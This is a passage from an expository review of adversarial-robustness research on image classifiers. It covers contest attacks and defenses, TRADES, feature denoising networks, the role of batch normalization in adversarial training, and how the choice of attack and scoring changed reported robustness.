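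Earlier attacks that looked for the smallest perturbation, such as Carlini-Wagner, minimized a weighted sum of its size and a penalty for failing to fool the network. The best weight varied enormously between images, by a factor of about 65,000 on MNIST, so these attacks spent most of their time searching for it. Rony and colleagues removed the weight by updating the direction and the length separately:

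$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\|_2},\qquad x^{t+1}=x+r^{t+1}\,\frac{\delta^{t+1}}{\|\delta^{t+1}\|_2}$$

$$r^{t+1}=\begin{cases}0.95\,r^{t} & \text{if } x^{t} \text{ fools the network}\\ 1.05\,r^{t} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The gradient sets the direction of the perturbation, and its length shrinks by 5% after a success and grows by 5% after a failure. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1, 100 steps took under ten minutes and gave an average perturbation length of 0.38. The Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and gave an average of 0.47.

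In the contest, the team computed two directions on each of its networks, one with this method and one from a single gradient. It queried the target to find how far along each direction the label changed, kept the shortest perturbation, and refined it with the Boundary Attack. Directions from adversarially trained networks transferred better than those from ordinary ones. The approach often failed to reach a chosen class, and when it did, the team's targeted attack returned a training photograph of that class.

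Petuum-CMU also relied on transfer. It ran three standard attacks on its own robust networks and submitted whichever result fooled the target with the smallest change.

The other two teams improved the random search. Team csy530216, from Tsinghua University, drew its noise on a grid of 10 by 10 points, enlarged it to 40 by 40 pixels and placed it in the middle of the image. This reduced the search from 12,288 values to 300. The attack also learned from its successful steps which of the 300 values to vary most.

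ttbrunner, the team of Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, replaced independent noise in each pixel with smooth patterns, because the leading defenses of 2017 had mostly filtered out fine-grained noise. It also tilted each random step toward the gradient of two baseline networks that the organizers had supplied. If those gradients are misleading, the search slows down but can still succeed, whereas a pure transfer attack may fail completely. The table gives the median perturbation length against the five best defenses after 1,000 queries, as Brunner and colleagues report it.

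| Targeted attack | Median length |
|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 20.2 |
| With smooth patterns | 15.1 |
| With smooth patterns and gradients | 9.5 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the team's ImageNet tests, a length of 9.5 corresponds to a typical change of about 22/255 per value. The team also tried pure guessing by adding random smooth patterns to the image and reducing their size after each success. That attack was good enough for the top ten in the untargeted track, so many of the other entries must have been weak.

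### The winning defenses

All three leading defenses used multi-step adversarial training. Petuum-CMU won with TRADES, a training method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(p(\theta,x),\,p(\theta,x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

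The first term rewards accuracy on clean images. In the second, p is the network's list of class probabilities and D measures how much the attack changes it. A smaller λ favors robustness over clean accuracy.

The TRADES penalty resembles adversarial logit pairing, which one of the organizers' baseline networks used. Logit pairing finds an adversarial example by raising the classification loss, then penalizes a different quantity, the distance between logits. In TRADES, the attack maximizes the same difference that training then reduces. Because this difference has zero gradient at the original image, the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

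On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, TRADES had 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network from Mądry's group. With 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell only to 56.4%, whereas the accuracy of logit pairing networks had collapsed under longer attacks. TRADES had 84.9% accuracy on clean images, compared with 87.3% for Mądry's network.

In the contest, the team averaged three ResNets trained this way, with half the weight on the largest. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the mean length of the perturbations needed to fool this defense was 11.41% greater than for the runner-up, although the official score was the median.

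The runner-up, Wilson, trained on a mixture of PGD examples and examples computed on other networks, as in ensemble adversarial training. Tramèr's group had used single-step examples, but Wilson used an iterative attack and stopped it as soon as it fooled a PGD-trained network. Examples computed without this early stop did not improve the defense.

JeromeR trained on the closest adversarial examples its attack could find. Rony and colleagues report that this method reached 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the network from Mądry's group. The comparison favors JeromeR's method because Mądry's group trained its network with a limit on the change to each pixel value rather than on Euclidean length.

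### What each contest could detect

CAAD was good at finding defenses that failed against at least one of many attacks. A randomized defense had to answer correctly 48 times for each image, so a weak one was unlikely to succeed by luck. But the attacks were not designed for any particular defense, so an entry could score well because nobody had anticipated its preprocessing, as in 2017. The large perturbation limit also pushed most scores close to zero, which made it hard to tell whether a defense would have resisted attacks at a limit of 16/255.

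The Adversarial Vision Challenge could reveal weaknesses specific to one model, since attackers tested their images on that model before submitting them. It could also distinguish between defenses that would all have failed at a single large limit on the size of changes. However, its median score did not measure robustness on the most vulnerable images, so a defense that fails under tiny changes on 40% of the images can have the same score as one that fails only under large changes. The ban on randomness also prevented the contest from testing defenses like random resizing.

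A persistent attacker might use far more than the 1,000 queries allowed, and nobody in the contest had access to a defense's gradients. Brendel and colleagues therefore ran four gradient-based white-box attacks on the three leading defenses afterward. These defenses improved substantially on the baseline defenses under the contest's attacks, but only slightly under the white-box attacks. The best contest attacks were much closer in strength to the white-box attacks than the organizers' baseline attacks were.

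## Feature denoising networks

In December 2018, Cihang Xie, one of the researchers behind random resizing, and four colleagues published the method used by the network that won CAAD 2018. They trained networks against PGD on full-size ImageNet photographs and put small denoising blocks between the layers. Their best ResNet kept 42.6% accuracy under 2,000 steps of a targeted white-box attack at 16/255, a perturbation limit at which earlier ImageNet defenses had lost almost all their accuracy. Most of this robustness came from the adversarial training, and the blocks added about three percentage points.

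### Noise inside the network

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, appears at each position in the image. Xie and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50's feature maps for clean photographs and their adversarial copies. In one example, a map from the middle of the network responded mainly to meaningful parts of a clean photograph of a digital clock. For the adversarial copy, which the network labeled a space heater, the same map also responded strongly in irrelevant regions.

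The perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel but not the change to the network's features. Liao's group had tried to address this by denoising the image before classification, but that defense failed against white-box attackers. Xie's group put denoising layers inside the network and trained them together with all the other layers, using attacks whose gradients passed through the denoising layers.

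The evidence for feature noise is visual. Xie and colleagues found the noise hard to measure because adding a denoising block changes the size of all the features, which makes two networks difficult to compare. They therefore could not show that less noise is associated with more robustness, and the evidence that the blocks help is accuracy under attack.

### How a denoising block works

The best blocks use non-local means, a method from 2005 for removing noise from photographs. A photograph usually contains many similar patches, and random noise differs from one patch to the next, so averaging similar patches cancels noise and keeps content. In the network, the block replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

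$$y_i=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j} f(h_i,h_j)\,h_j, \qquad f(h_i,h_j)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,u(h_i)^{\top}v(h_j)\Big), \qquad C=\sum_j f(h_i,h_j)$$

Here h_i is the list of features at position i, d is the number of features, and u and v are learned linear maps. The weight f is large when two positions have similar features. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, use the same calculation under the name self-attention.

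In an invented example, a map has four positions and two features, and u and v leave the features unchanged. The first three positions lie on the same object and should have the features (2, 0), but an attack has added 1 to the second feature at position 3. The table shows how much each position contributes to the new value at position 3.

| Position | Features | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, object | (2, 0) | 24.5% |
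| 2, object | (2, 0) | 24.5% |
| 3, object with noise | (2, 1) | 49.6% |
| 4, background | (0, 0) | 1.4% |

The weighted average is (1.97, 0.50). The noise has fallen by half, while the real signal has hardly changed.

Averaging can also remove useful detail, so the block does not simply pass on the result. It sends y through a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the features at each position without looking at neighboring positions, and adds the output to the original features through a residual connection:

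$$z_i = h_i + W y_i$$

The learned matrix W sets the weight of the denoised version, y. If W leaves y unchanged, position 3 becomes (3.97, 1.50), and the noise falls from 50% of the signal to 38%. If W triples y, the noise falls to 31%.

The block by itself offers little protection against an attacker who knows about it. If the attack adds the same noise at all three object positions, averaging them preserves the noise, and the result at position 3 is (1.98, 0.99). Adversarial training has to adjust the other layers so that such coordinated noise is difficult to produce.

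Xie and colleagues also tried simpler operations in place of the weighted average. One uses the dot product of the features as the weight and needs no learned maps. A bilateral filter uses similar weights but averages only over a 3-by-3 neighborhood, and mean and median filters take the unweighted mean or the median of that neighborhood. The standard design had one block at the end of each of the ResNet's four main stages.

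### Training with 30 steps of PGD

For each batch, PGD ran for 30 steps with a step size of 1/255 and a budget of 16/255, targeting a randomly chosen class for each image. It started from a random point within the budget for 80% of the batches and from the clean images for the rest. Training then updated the network once, using only the adversarial images.

Each update took roughly 30 times as much computation as one in ordinary training. Xie and colleagues spread the work over 128 Nvidia V100 graphics cards with 32 images each, for a full batch of 4,096. Training for 110 passes through the data took about 38 hours for a plain ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a plain ResNet-152. The longer run would have taken about nine months on a single card.

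### Separating the blocks from the training

The next table compares two ResNet-152 networks trained this way, one plain and one with four denoising blocks. The attack is white-box PGD aimed at random classes with a budget of 16/255. The 100-step figure for the plain network comes from the later study by Xie and Yuille, which used the same training program and settings.

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
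|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The paper's abstract compares 55.7% with the 27.9% that Kannan's group had reported for logit pairing. The plain ResNet-152 scored 24.6 points higher than logit pairing, and the blocks added the other 3.2. The two projects used different networks and training settings, so the 24.6-point difference cannot be attributed to any single change.

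The ten-step attack is weak partly because its steps are too short. It starts at a random point within the budget and takes ten steps of 1.6, so a pixel value can move by at most 16 from its starting point. A value that starts 10 below the original can end no more than 6 above it, although the budget allows 16. Longer attacks can reach the whole range. Increasing the number of steps from 1,000 to 2,000 did little extra damage, so adding even more would probably not have changed the result much.

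A denoising block also adds parameters, which might themselves make the network more robust. Xie and colleagues therefore tested a "null" block, which keeps the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but does no averaging. They also tried adding four ordinary residual blocks. Under white-box attacks of up to 100 steps, every kind of denoising block, including the simple mean filter, did better than both alternatives. The null block has the same number of parameters as the mean and median versions, so parameters alone cannot explain the gain.

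The simple filters showed less benefit against transfer attacks. Against the five best attacks of 2017 at 32/255, the plain network had an all-or-nothing score of 43.1%. The null block raised it to 44.1%, and the local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%. Averaging over the whole image raised the score to 46.4%, and putting such a block after every residual block raised it to 49.5%.

Removing part of the denoising block did more harm than omitting the whole block. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy under a 100-step attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, about five points below the network without the block. Without the residual connection, the training loss never decreased. Smoothing the features therefore helped only when the network could learn how much of it to use.

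Networks with more blocks were not always more robust to white-box attacks either. The contest entry, a ResNeXt-101 with a block after every residual block, had 56.0% accuracy under ten attack steps but only 40.4% under 100, less than the ResNet-152 with four blocks. Its training settings differed slightly, so the comparison does not show whether the extra blocks caused the lower accuracy.

Adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. With ordinary training, the plain ResNet-152 scored 78.9% on them and the denoising version 79.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. With adversarial training, they scored 62.3% and 65.3%. This three-point advantage on clean images may explain part of the denoising network's advantage under attack. Under a 2,000-step attack, the plain network scored 39.2%, which is 63% of its clean accuracy, and the denoising network scored 42.6%. If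 the denoising network had kept the same share of its clean accuracy, it would have scored 41.1%, a lead more than half as large as the actual one.

### Why PGD training worked this time

Kurakin's group tried training on iterative examples in 2016 and gave up, and Kannan's networks of early 2018 failed under longer attacks. Both groups mixed clean and adversarial images in each batch, as Kurakin's group had recommended. Xie and Yuille tested this practice in 2019 by retraining the plain ResNet-152 in several ways, always with 30 steps of PGD at 16/255.

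| Images in each batch | Normalization | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial | Batch | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Clean and adversarial, with logit pairing | Batch | 73.5% | 48.8% | 34.1% | 23.0% |
| Adversarial only | Batch | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial | Separate for each kind | 64.4% | 51.8% | 40.9% | 38.3% |
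| Clean and adversarial | Group | 67.5% | 52.1% | 41.9% | 39.0% |

Training without clean images raised accuracy under the longest attack by 18.3 points, more than five times as much as the denoising blocks did. A ten-step test would not have shown this, because the plain network trained on mixed batches scored 56.2% under ten steps, slightly more than the denoising network. It also had almost normal accuracy on clean photographs.

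Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalization, which rescales each feature h using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the batch:

$$\hat{h}=\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Batch normalization normalizes each feature using the batch mean and standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 on adversarial ones. A batch with equal numbers of both has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.87. After normalization, the clean features have mean −0.53 and standard deviation 0.53, and the adversarial features have mean +0.53 and standard deviation 1.07. The next layer therefore receives two different distributions, although normalization should have given it one.

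Real networks showed the same kind of mismatch, with larger means and variances on adversarial images. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) also found clearly different statistics in two ResNet-26 networks, one given ordinary training and the other adversarial training.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence for this explanation. In one network, Xie and Yuille kept the mixed training images but gave the clean and adversarial ones separate normalization layers. In the other, they used group normalization, which computes its statistics from one image at a time. Both networks were about as robust as the one trained only on adversarial images, so clean images did not reduce robustness once the statistics were separate.

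With separate normalization, the network also reached 79.3% accuracy on clean photographs when it used the normalization layers meant for them. A deployed classifier cannot choose its layers this way, because it has no information about whether an incoming image is adversarial. The 64.4% in the table is the accuracy on clean photographs with the layers meant for adversarial images.

Filters learned from adversarial images seem to work for clean images too. Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalization layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. The reverse experiment, which kept the filters from ordinary training and retrained the normalization layers on adversarial images, gave 0% accuracy against a 2,000-step attack.

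### Short training attacks and the logit pairing failure

Mixed batches also made the number of PGD steps in training far more important. The table gives accuracy under the 2,000-step attack.

| Images in each batch | 5 training steps | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial | 0.0% | 3.2% | 13.6% | 20.9% |
| Clean and adversarial, with logit pairing | 0.3% | 3.3% | 19.2% | 23.0% |
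| Adversarial only | 35.9% | 36.8% | 38.2% | 39.2% |

With adversarial images only, five steps gave nearly the same robustness as thirty. With mixed batches and ordinary batch normalization, five steps gave none.

These experiments help explain what happened to adversarial logit pairing. Xie and Yuille followed the published settings as closely as they could, with ten training steps and a ResNet-101. Their copy had 38.1% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 2.1% under 2,000. It used full-size photographs, so the small images in the test by Engstrom's group did not cause the failure. Changing the optimizer, the learning rate, the starting points, the number of graphics cards and the network left accuracy under the 2,000-step attack at 3.3% or less. Raising the number of training steps from 10 to 30 increased accuracy to 23.0%.

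Mixed batches were probably part of the reason for the 2016 failure, but they may not have been all of it. Xie and Yuille did not rerun the 2016 recipe. Kurakin and colleagues also saw a large drop in clean accuracy, while the mixed-batch networks of 2019 kept about 78%.

Xie and Yuille found that mixing clean and adversarial images in training worked when the perturbation limit was 8/255, and they noted that networks trained this way on smaller datasets had also been robust. They suggested that clean and adversarial images differ less in these cases, so one set of normalization statistics can work for both.

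### Cheaper and larger gains

Batch normalization also behaves differently in training and in use. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, but afterward it uses fixed averages collected during training. In the adversarially trained network, the batch and averaged variances still differed for some features at the end of training. Xie and Yuille switched to the fixed averages for the last ten passes through the data, which raised accuracy against a 2,000-step attack from 39.2% to 42.2% without extra computation.

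That is almost as large as the gain from the denoising blocks. The experiments did not combine the two changes, so they do not show whether the other change would add another three points to a network with denoising blocks.

With the same change to normalization, adding layers further raised accuracy under a 2,000-step attack, from 42.2% with 152 layers to 43.8% with 200, 44.6% with 338 and 46.7% with 638. Clean accuracy rose by five or six points over the same range. In ordinary training, going from 152 to 338 layers improved accuracy by only 0.5 points. These results partly support the 2016 suggestion that robustness on ImageNet requires much larger networks.

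### Untargeted attacks

Both Xie's group and Xie and Yuille used only targeted attacks in their white-box tests. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran a strong untargeted attack on the same kinds of network. At each step, the attack raised the score of the leading wrong class relative to the true one. It took 200 steps from each of 20 random starts and counted as successful on an image if any start fooled the network. It used the optimizer Adam, which adapts the step size for each pixel value, instead of using only the gradient's sign.

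For 16/255, Qin and colleagues attacked the networks Xie's group had published, and for 4/255 they trained their own versions. All the networks in the table are ResNet-152s, and the tests used the first 1,000 images of the test set. The last column gives the share of images that a targeted attack caused the network to classify as a randomly chosen class.

| Budget | Training | Clean | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success, targeted attack |
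|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | PGD | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | PGD with denoising blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | Local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | PGD | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | PGD with denoising blocks | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255 | Local linearity | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

The denoising network kept only 7.5% accuracy under the untargeted attack at 16/255. This is compatible with the 42.6% that Xie and colleagues reported, because they used a targeted attack, which aimed at a randomly chosen class. Their paper states that its white-box attacks are targeted, but the abstract does not, so a reader could easily take 42.6% as the accuracy under any change within the budget. The 7.5% figure is more relevant to a defender who needs the right answer.

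The blocks made almost no difference in these tests. Out of 1,000 images, the denoising network classified 8 fewer correctly than the plain one at 4/255 and 12 more at 16/255. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) reports exactly the same untargeted accuracies as Qin's group for the plain and denoising networks. Both teams worked at DeepMind and had two researchers in common, so the table probably repeats the earlier measurements and should not count as a second test.

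Even these untargeted figures may be too high. A multi-targeted attack aims at every wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt does. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues used it in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) to lower the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group to 44.0% and that of TRADES to 53.1%. The attack also lowered the accuracy of one of Qin's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks from 55.3% to 49.8%. Qin and colleagues did not run it on ImageNet, because looping over 1,000 classes could take several days even on 50 graphics cards.

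### Training for a straighter loss surface

The local linearity method in the table punishes the curved loss surfaces that cause gradient masking. It measures how far the true loss can depart from a straight-line prediction within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big|L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\Big|$$

A perturbation within the budget can change the loss by at most γ plus the change the gradient predicts. Training adds penalties for both quantities to the loss on clean images. GradAlign, described earlier, has the same aim but works by comparing gradient directions.

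On CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 in networks trained with one or two steps of PGD and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more. Penalizing γ directly let Qin and colleagues train their ImageNet network at 4/255 with only two steps. Training took 7 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, compared with 36 hours for 30-step PGD, and accuracy under the untargeted attack was 7.3 points higher. At 16/255, however, the method needed ten steps, lost more than ten points of clean accuracy and was no more robust than the others.

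Since every method scored below 8% at 16/255, Qin and colleagues suggested that the budget was too large. Their attack on a photograph of a bobsled erased the curb beside the track and added faint objects to the white background. Zoran's group saw a beaver's head appear in an attacked photograph of a wallet. A perturbation of 16/255 may look like slight noise when it is made to fool an ordinary network, but one made to fool a robust network can contain recognizable shapes, so an error on such an image is weaker evidence of a flaw in the network.

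### Longer attacks, more starts and a different optimizer

Zoran and colleagues ran their own targeted attacks on the denoising network to compare it with a model that processes the features of a ResNet-152 in 16 steps, selecting which regions to attend to at each step. The table gives accuracy at 16/255 for networks trained with 30 steps of PGD. The 10,000-step attack covered 2,200 images.

| Targeted attack | Plain ResNet-152 | Denoising network | Attention model |
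|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 53.3% | 56.3% | 55.1% |
| 100 steps | 39.6% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 36.2% | 43.4% | 46.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 36.8% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| 1,000 steps, 100 random starts | 35.8% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| 250 steps with Adam | 26.4% | 33.0% | 36.8% |

The original result held up well under the same kind of attack. The denoising network had 43.0% accuracy after 10,000 steps, five times as many as Xie's group had used, and using 100 random starts lowered its accuracy at 1,000 steps by only two points. Logit pairing networks had lost nearly all their accuracy under much weaker attacks.

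Changing the optimizer lowered the denoising network's accuracy more than any number of extra steps did. With Adam, 250 steps cut accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 44.2% for 250 ordinary steps. The share of images that reached the target class rose by less, from 30.7% to 35.0%, so more than half of the additional errors were other wrong classes. Because this attack had the same budget and the same kind of target as the original test, the 42.6% figure overestimated accuracy under the best targeted attack by at least nine points. The network still had real robustness, and it stayed 6.6 points ahead of the plain network.

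The size of that lead is uncertain. At 1,000 steps, Zoran's group measured a 7.2-point gap between the plain and denoising networks, about twice the gap in the original paper. The denoising network scored about the same in both studies, but Zoran's plain network did about three points worse than Xie's. That difference, between two plain networks with nearly the same training, is about as large as the benefit Xie's group reported for the denoising blocks.

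Zoran and colleagues also ran SPSA, the attack without gradients, on 1,000 images. It left the denoising network with 63.7% accuracy and the plain one with 61.9%, both within about two points of their clean accuracy. Gradient attacks reduced accuracy far more, as expected if the gradients are informative. This is only weak evidence against masking, because SPSA barely worked on either network and had also failed to reveal the masking in clean logit pairing. The small effect of extra steps and extra starts is better evidence that the denoising network's robustness is real.

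### Feature denoising since 2020

Most later evaluations use AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it. For perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of one ImageNet ResNet-50 from a reported 35.1% to 28.3%. Nobody seems to have published an AutoAttack result for the denoising ResNet-152, so it is unclear how accurate it would be under this attack.

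Research on similar modules gives reason for caution about small gains under PGD. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe Xie's block as one of a family of plug-in modules that make a network's internal features more robust. They compared seven later methods with their own, A3, which rescales the features in each channel, but did not test Xie's block. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

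| Added module | 20 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| CAS (2021) | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| CIFS (2021) | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| FPCM (2023) | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| A3 (2026) | 58.7% | 47.3% |

CAS and CIFS, which suppress channels that seem unreliable, raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack. A3 gained 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, the same network had 16.4% accuracy under AutoAttack without a module and between 15.2% and 18.3% with one. The denoising blocks' three-point gain under PGD could therefore shrink or disappear under a stronger attack.

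Other researchers studied how the basic shape of a network affects its robustness. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained and tested more than 1,200 networks and found that, for the same amount of computation, deep and narrow ones were more robust than wide and shallow ones. *RobArch* (2023) found a similar pattern on ImageNet, although extra depth eventually stopped helping. It also recommends shrinking the image less in the first layers, removing one normalization layer from each block, and adding units that rescale whole channels. The smallest RobArch network beat a ResNet-50 by 9.2 points under AutoAttack, and the largest set a new record on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers.

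## How the choice of attack and score changed the verdict

The feature denoising network's accuracy at 16/255 fell from 42.6% to 7.5% when a stronger attack aimed for any wrong class instead of a specific one. Most of the drop came from this change of goal, and some came from a better optimizer. The reported accuracy of the other early ImageNet defenses was also partly due to how they were tested.

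The table gives the main early figures and the test behind each. The two figures with an asterisk come from the same kind of test. Comparing any other pair would be misleading, because their tests differ in at least one condition that strongly affects accuracy.

| Defense | What the attacker knew | Goal | Steps | ε | Scoring | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step training | Everything | Least likely class | 1 | 16 | All images | 73.9% |
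| Ensemble training (Inception-ResNet) | Other networks | Varied | 1 or more | 16 | Worst of 20 attacks | 73.0% |
| Guided denoiser, own test | Classifier, but not denoiser | Any wrong class | 1 and 4 | 16 | Two attacks together | 69.2% |
| Guided denoiser, 2017 contest | Other networks | Varied | Varied | 4 to 16 | Average over 145 attacks, easy images | 95.3% |
| Random resizing | Network, but only 21 placements | Any wrong class | 1 | 10 | Only images classified correctly before the attack | 32.8% |
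| Adversarial logit pairing | Everything | Chosen class | 10 | 16 | All images | 27.9%* |
| Feature denoising | Everything | Chosen class | 10 | 16 | All images | 55.7%* |
| Feature denoising | Everything | Chosen class | 2,000 | 16 | All images | 42.6% |
| Feature denoising, 2018 contest | Other networks | Varied | Varied | 32 | Correct under all 48 attacks | 50.6% |

In the last column, single-step training scores 31 points higher than feature denoising does under its longest attack, but an iterative attack with the same budget cut the accuracy of single-step training to 1.5%. The table leaves out the image transformations from Guo's group because the group limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

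### Random targets

Robust accuracy is higher when the attack must produce a randomly chosen wrong class, because errors that are easier to cause don't count. Brendel and colleagues' attack made an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify 63% of the images with a budget of about 0.15/255. It needed about 0.5/255, more than three times as much, to produce a given wrong class equally often.

The practice of using random targets came from research on attacks. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) broke four systems for detecting adversarial examples, using random targets throughout. They considered untargeted attacks about an order of magnitude easier, so success with random targets implied success at the easier task. Because untargeted attacks are easier to carry out, they test a defense more severely.

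There is still a good argument for targeted tests on ImageNet, since confusing two breeds of dog may matter little. In some applications, only one kind of error matters. Carlini and colleagues cite malware detection, where a defender may worry about malicious programs that pass as harmless but not about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

However, choosing a random target is a crude way to exclude harmless errors, because it also stops the attacker from trying almost all the harmful ones. If the target for a husky is "airplane", the attack doesn't try "ambulance", even if that would be easier. Letting the attacker aim for any class that isn't a dog would answer the objection about breeds without giving the defense this advantage. Researchers who report only random targets should at least say so beside the headline figure, which the abstract of the feature denoising paper failed to do.

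### Too few steps

An attack that stops early may miss the worst image within the perturbation budget, making the model look more robust than it is. The clearest case is logit pairing, a defense that Engstrom and colleagues broke with a longer attack.

In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini suggests 1,000 steps as a safe starting point, because any realistic attacker who can run 10 or 100 steps can also run 1,000. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one group needed a million in some cases. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often.

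The feature denoising network passed that convergence check, yet an attack with a different optimizer later lowered its accuracy further in far fewer steps. Convergence shows that more steps of the same attack would gain little, but it doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

### Hidden defenses and secret randomness

An attacker who does not know about a defense optimizes the image for a system without it, as in the original tests of the guided denoiser. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker only as a first check. In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues write that he and Wagner regret not making this explicit, and they discourage researchers from citing the 2017 paper to justify such tests.

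The guidelines allow a defender some secrets, as cryptographers allow a secret key. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to work it out. Adding one fixed random vector to a network's outputs would fail the second condition, because the attacker could compare the observed outputs with the expected ones and subtract the difference. A defense may make fresh random choices for every image, provided the attacker knows how it makes them.

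Random resizing met these conditions, but its designers tested it with too weak an attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking a random defense by fixing the random choice and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the attack is probably faulty, and randomness is not the reason it failed.

### Averages and easy images

Averaging over many attacks can hide one that works, as it did for the guided denoiser in the 2017 contest. Random testing misses rare failures for a similar reason. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker looks for it directly.

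Adding more attacks doesn't help much if they are similar, as the basic iterative method and PGD are. Carlini and colleagues prefer to use a few attacks that differ from each other, tune each one to the defense, and score the results image by image.

The choice of images also affected the scores. The 2017 contest favored easy photographs, and the tests of random resizing and pixel deflection left out images that the network had misclassified before the attack. Leaving these out separates the attack's effect from the network's ordinary mistakes, but it means the scores are percentages of only the images the network originally classified correctly. Inception v3 classifies about 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so 32.8% of those images is only about 26% of all images.

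The choice of test images can also favor photographs that lie far from any class boundary. According to Uesato and colleagues, random resizing was originally tested only on images that every network in a fixed group classified correctly. They drew 1,000 images at random instead, and said this was why their figures for the original attack differed from the published ones.

### Where the early figures were fair or too low

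Some early defenses claimed only to resist attackers without access to the model, the kind a company faces if it keeps its weights secret. A white-box attack is the wrong test for these defenses. Carlini and colleagues say that anyone who tries to break a defense should stay within the conditions its designers stated. Uesato and colleagues called much of the reported white-box progress illusory, but they credited ensemble training and the guided denoiser with real progress against attackers without access.

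It is hard to decide how little an attacker with limited knowledge of a defense should be allowed to know. The 2017 contest gave attackers less information about the final defenses than Athalye and colleagues think a convincing test should, and better transfer attacks soon made the contest's scores out of date.

The perturbation budget had the opposite effect. Most early papers used 16/255, and 4/255 later became usual on ImageNet. In untargeted tests by Qin's group, feature denoising was about five times as accurate at 4/255 as at 16/255. Comparing an early figure at 16/255 with a recent one at 4/255 therefore makes the early network look much worse than it was.

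However, the defenses that failed would also have failed with a smaller budget. The single-step network of 2016, the guided denoiser, JPEG compression and random resizing all lost most or all of their accuracy at 4/255 or less.

### Guidelines and adaptive attacks

By 2019 Carlini and eight co-authors had written guidelines for avoiding these failures. The co-authors included Goodfellow, Kurakin, Mądry, Athalye and Brendel, who between them had built or broken many of the defenses described here. Under the guidelines, designers should state what the attacker knows, wants and may change, and then try as hard as possible to defeat their own defense.

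They also recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget until accuracy falls to chance. An attack that can change each pixel value by half the brightness range can turn any image plain gray, so if a network still beats chance at that budget, the attack must be faulty.

Another recommendation is to release the code and the exact network behind the published results. Athalye's group had spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defenses as evaluating them. Nobody could settle the dispute over logit pairing without the exact network.

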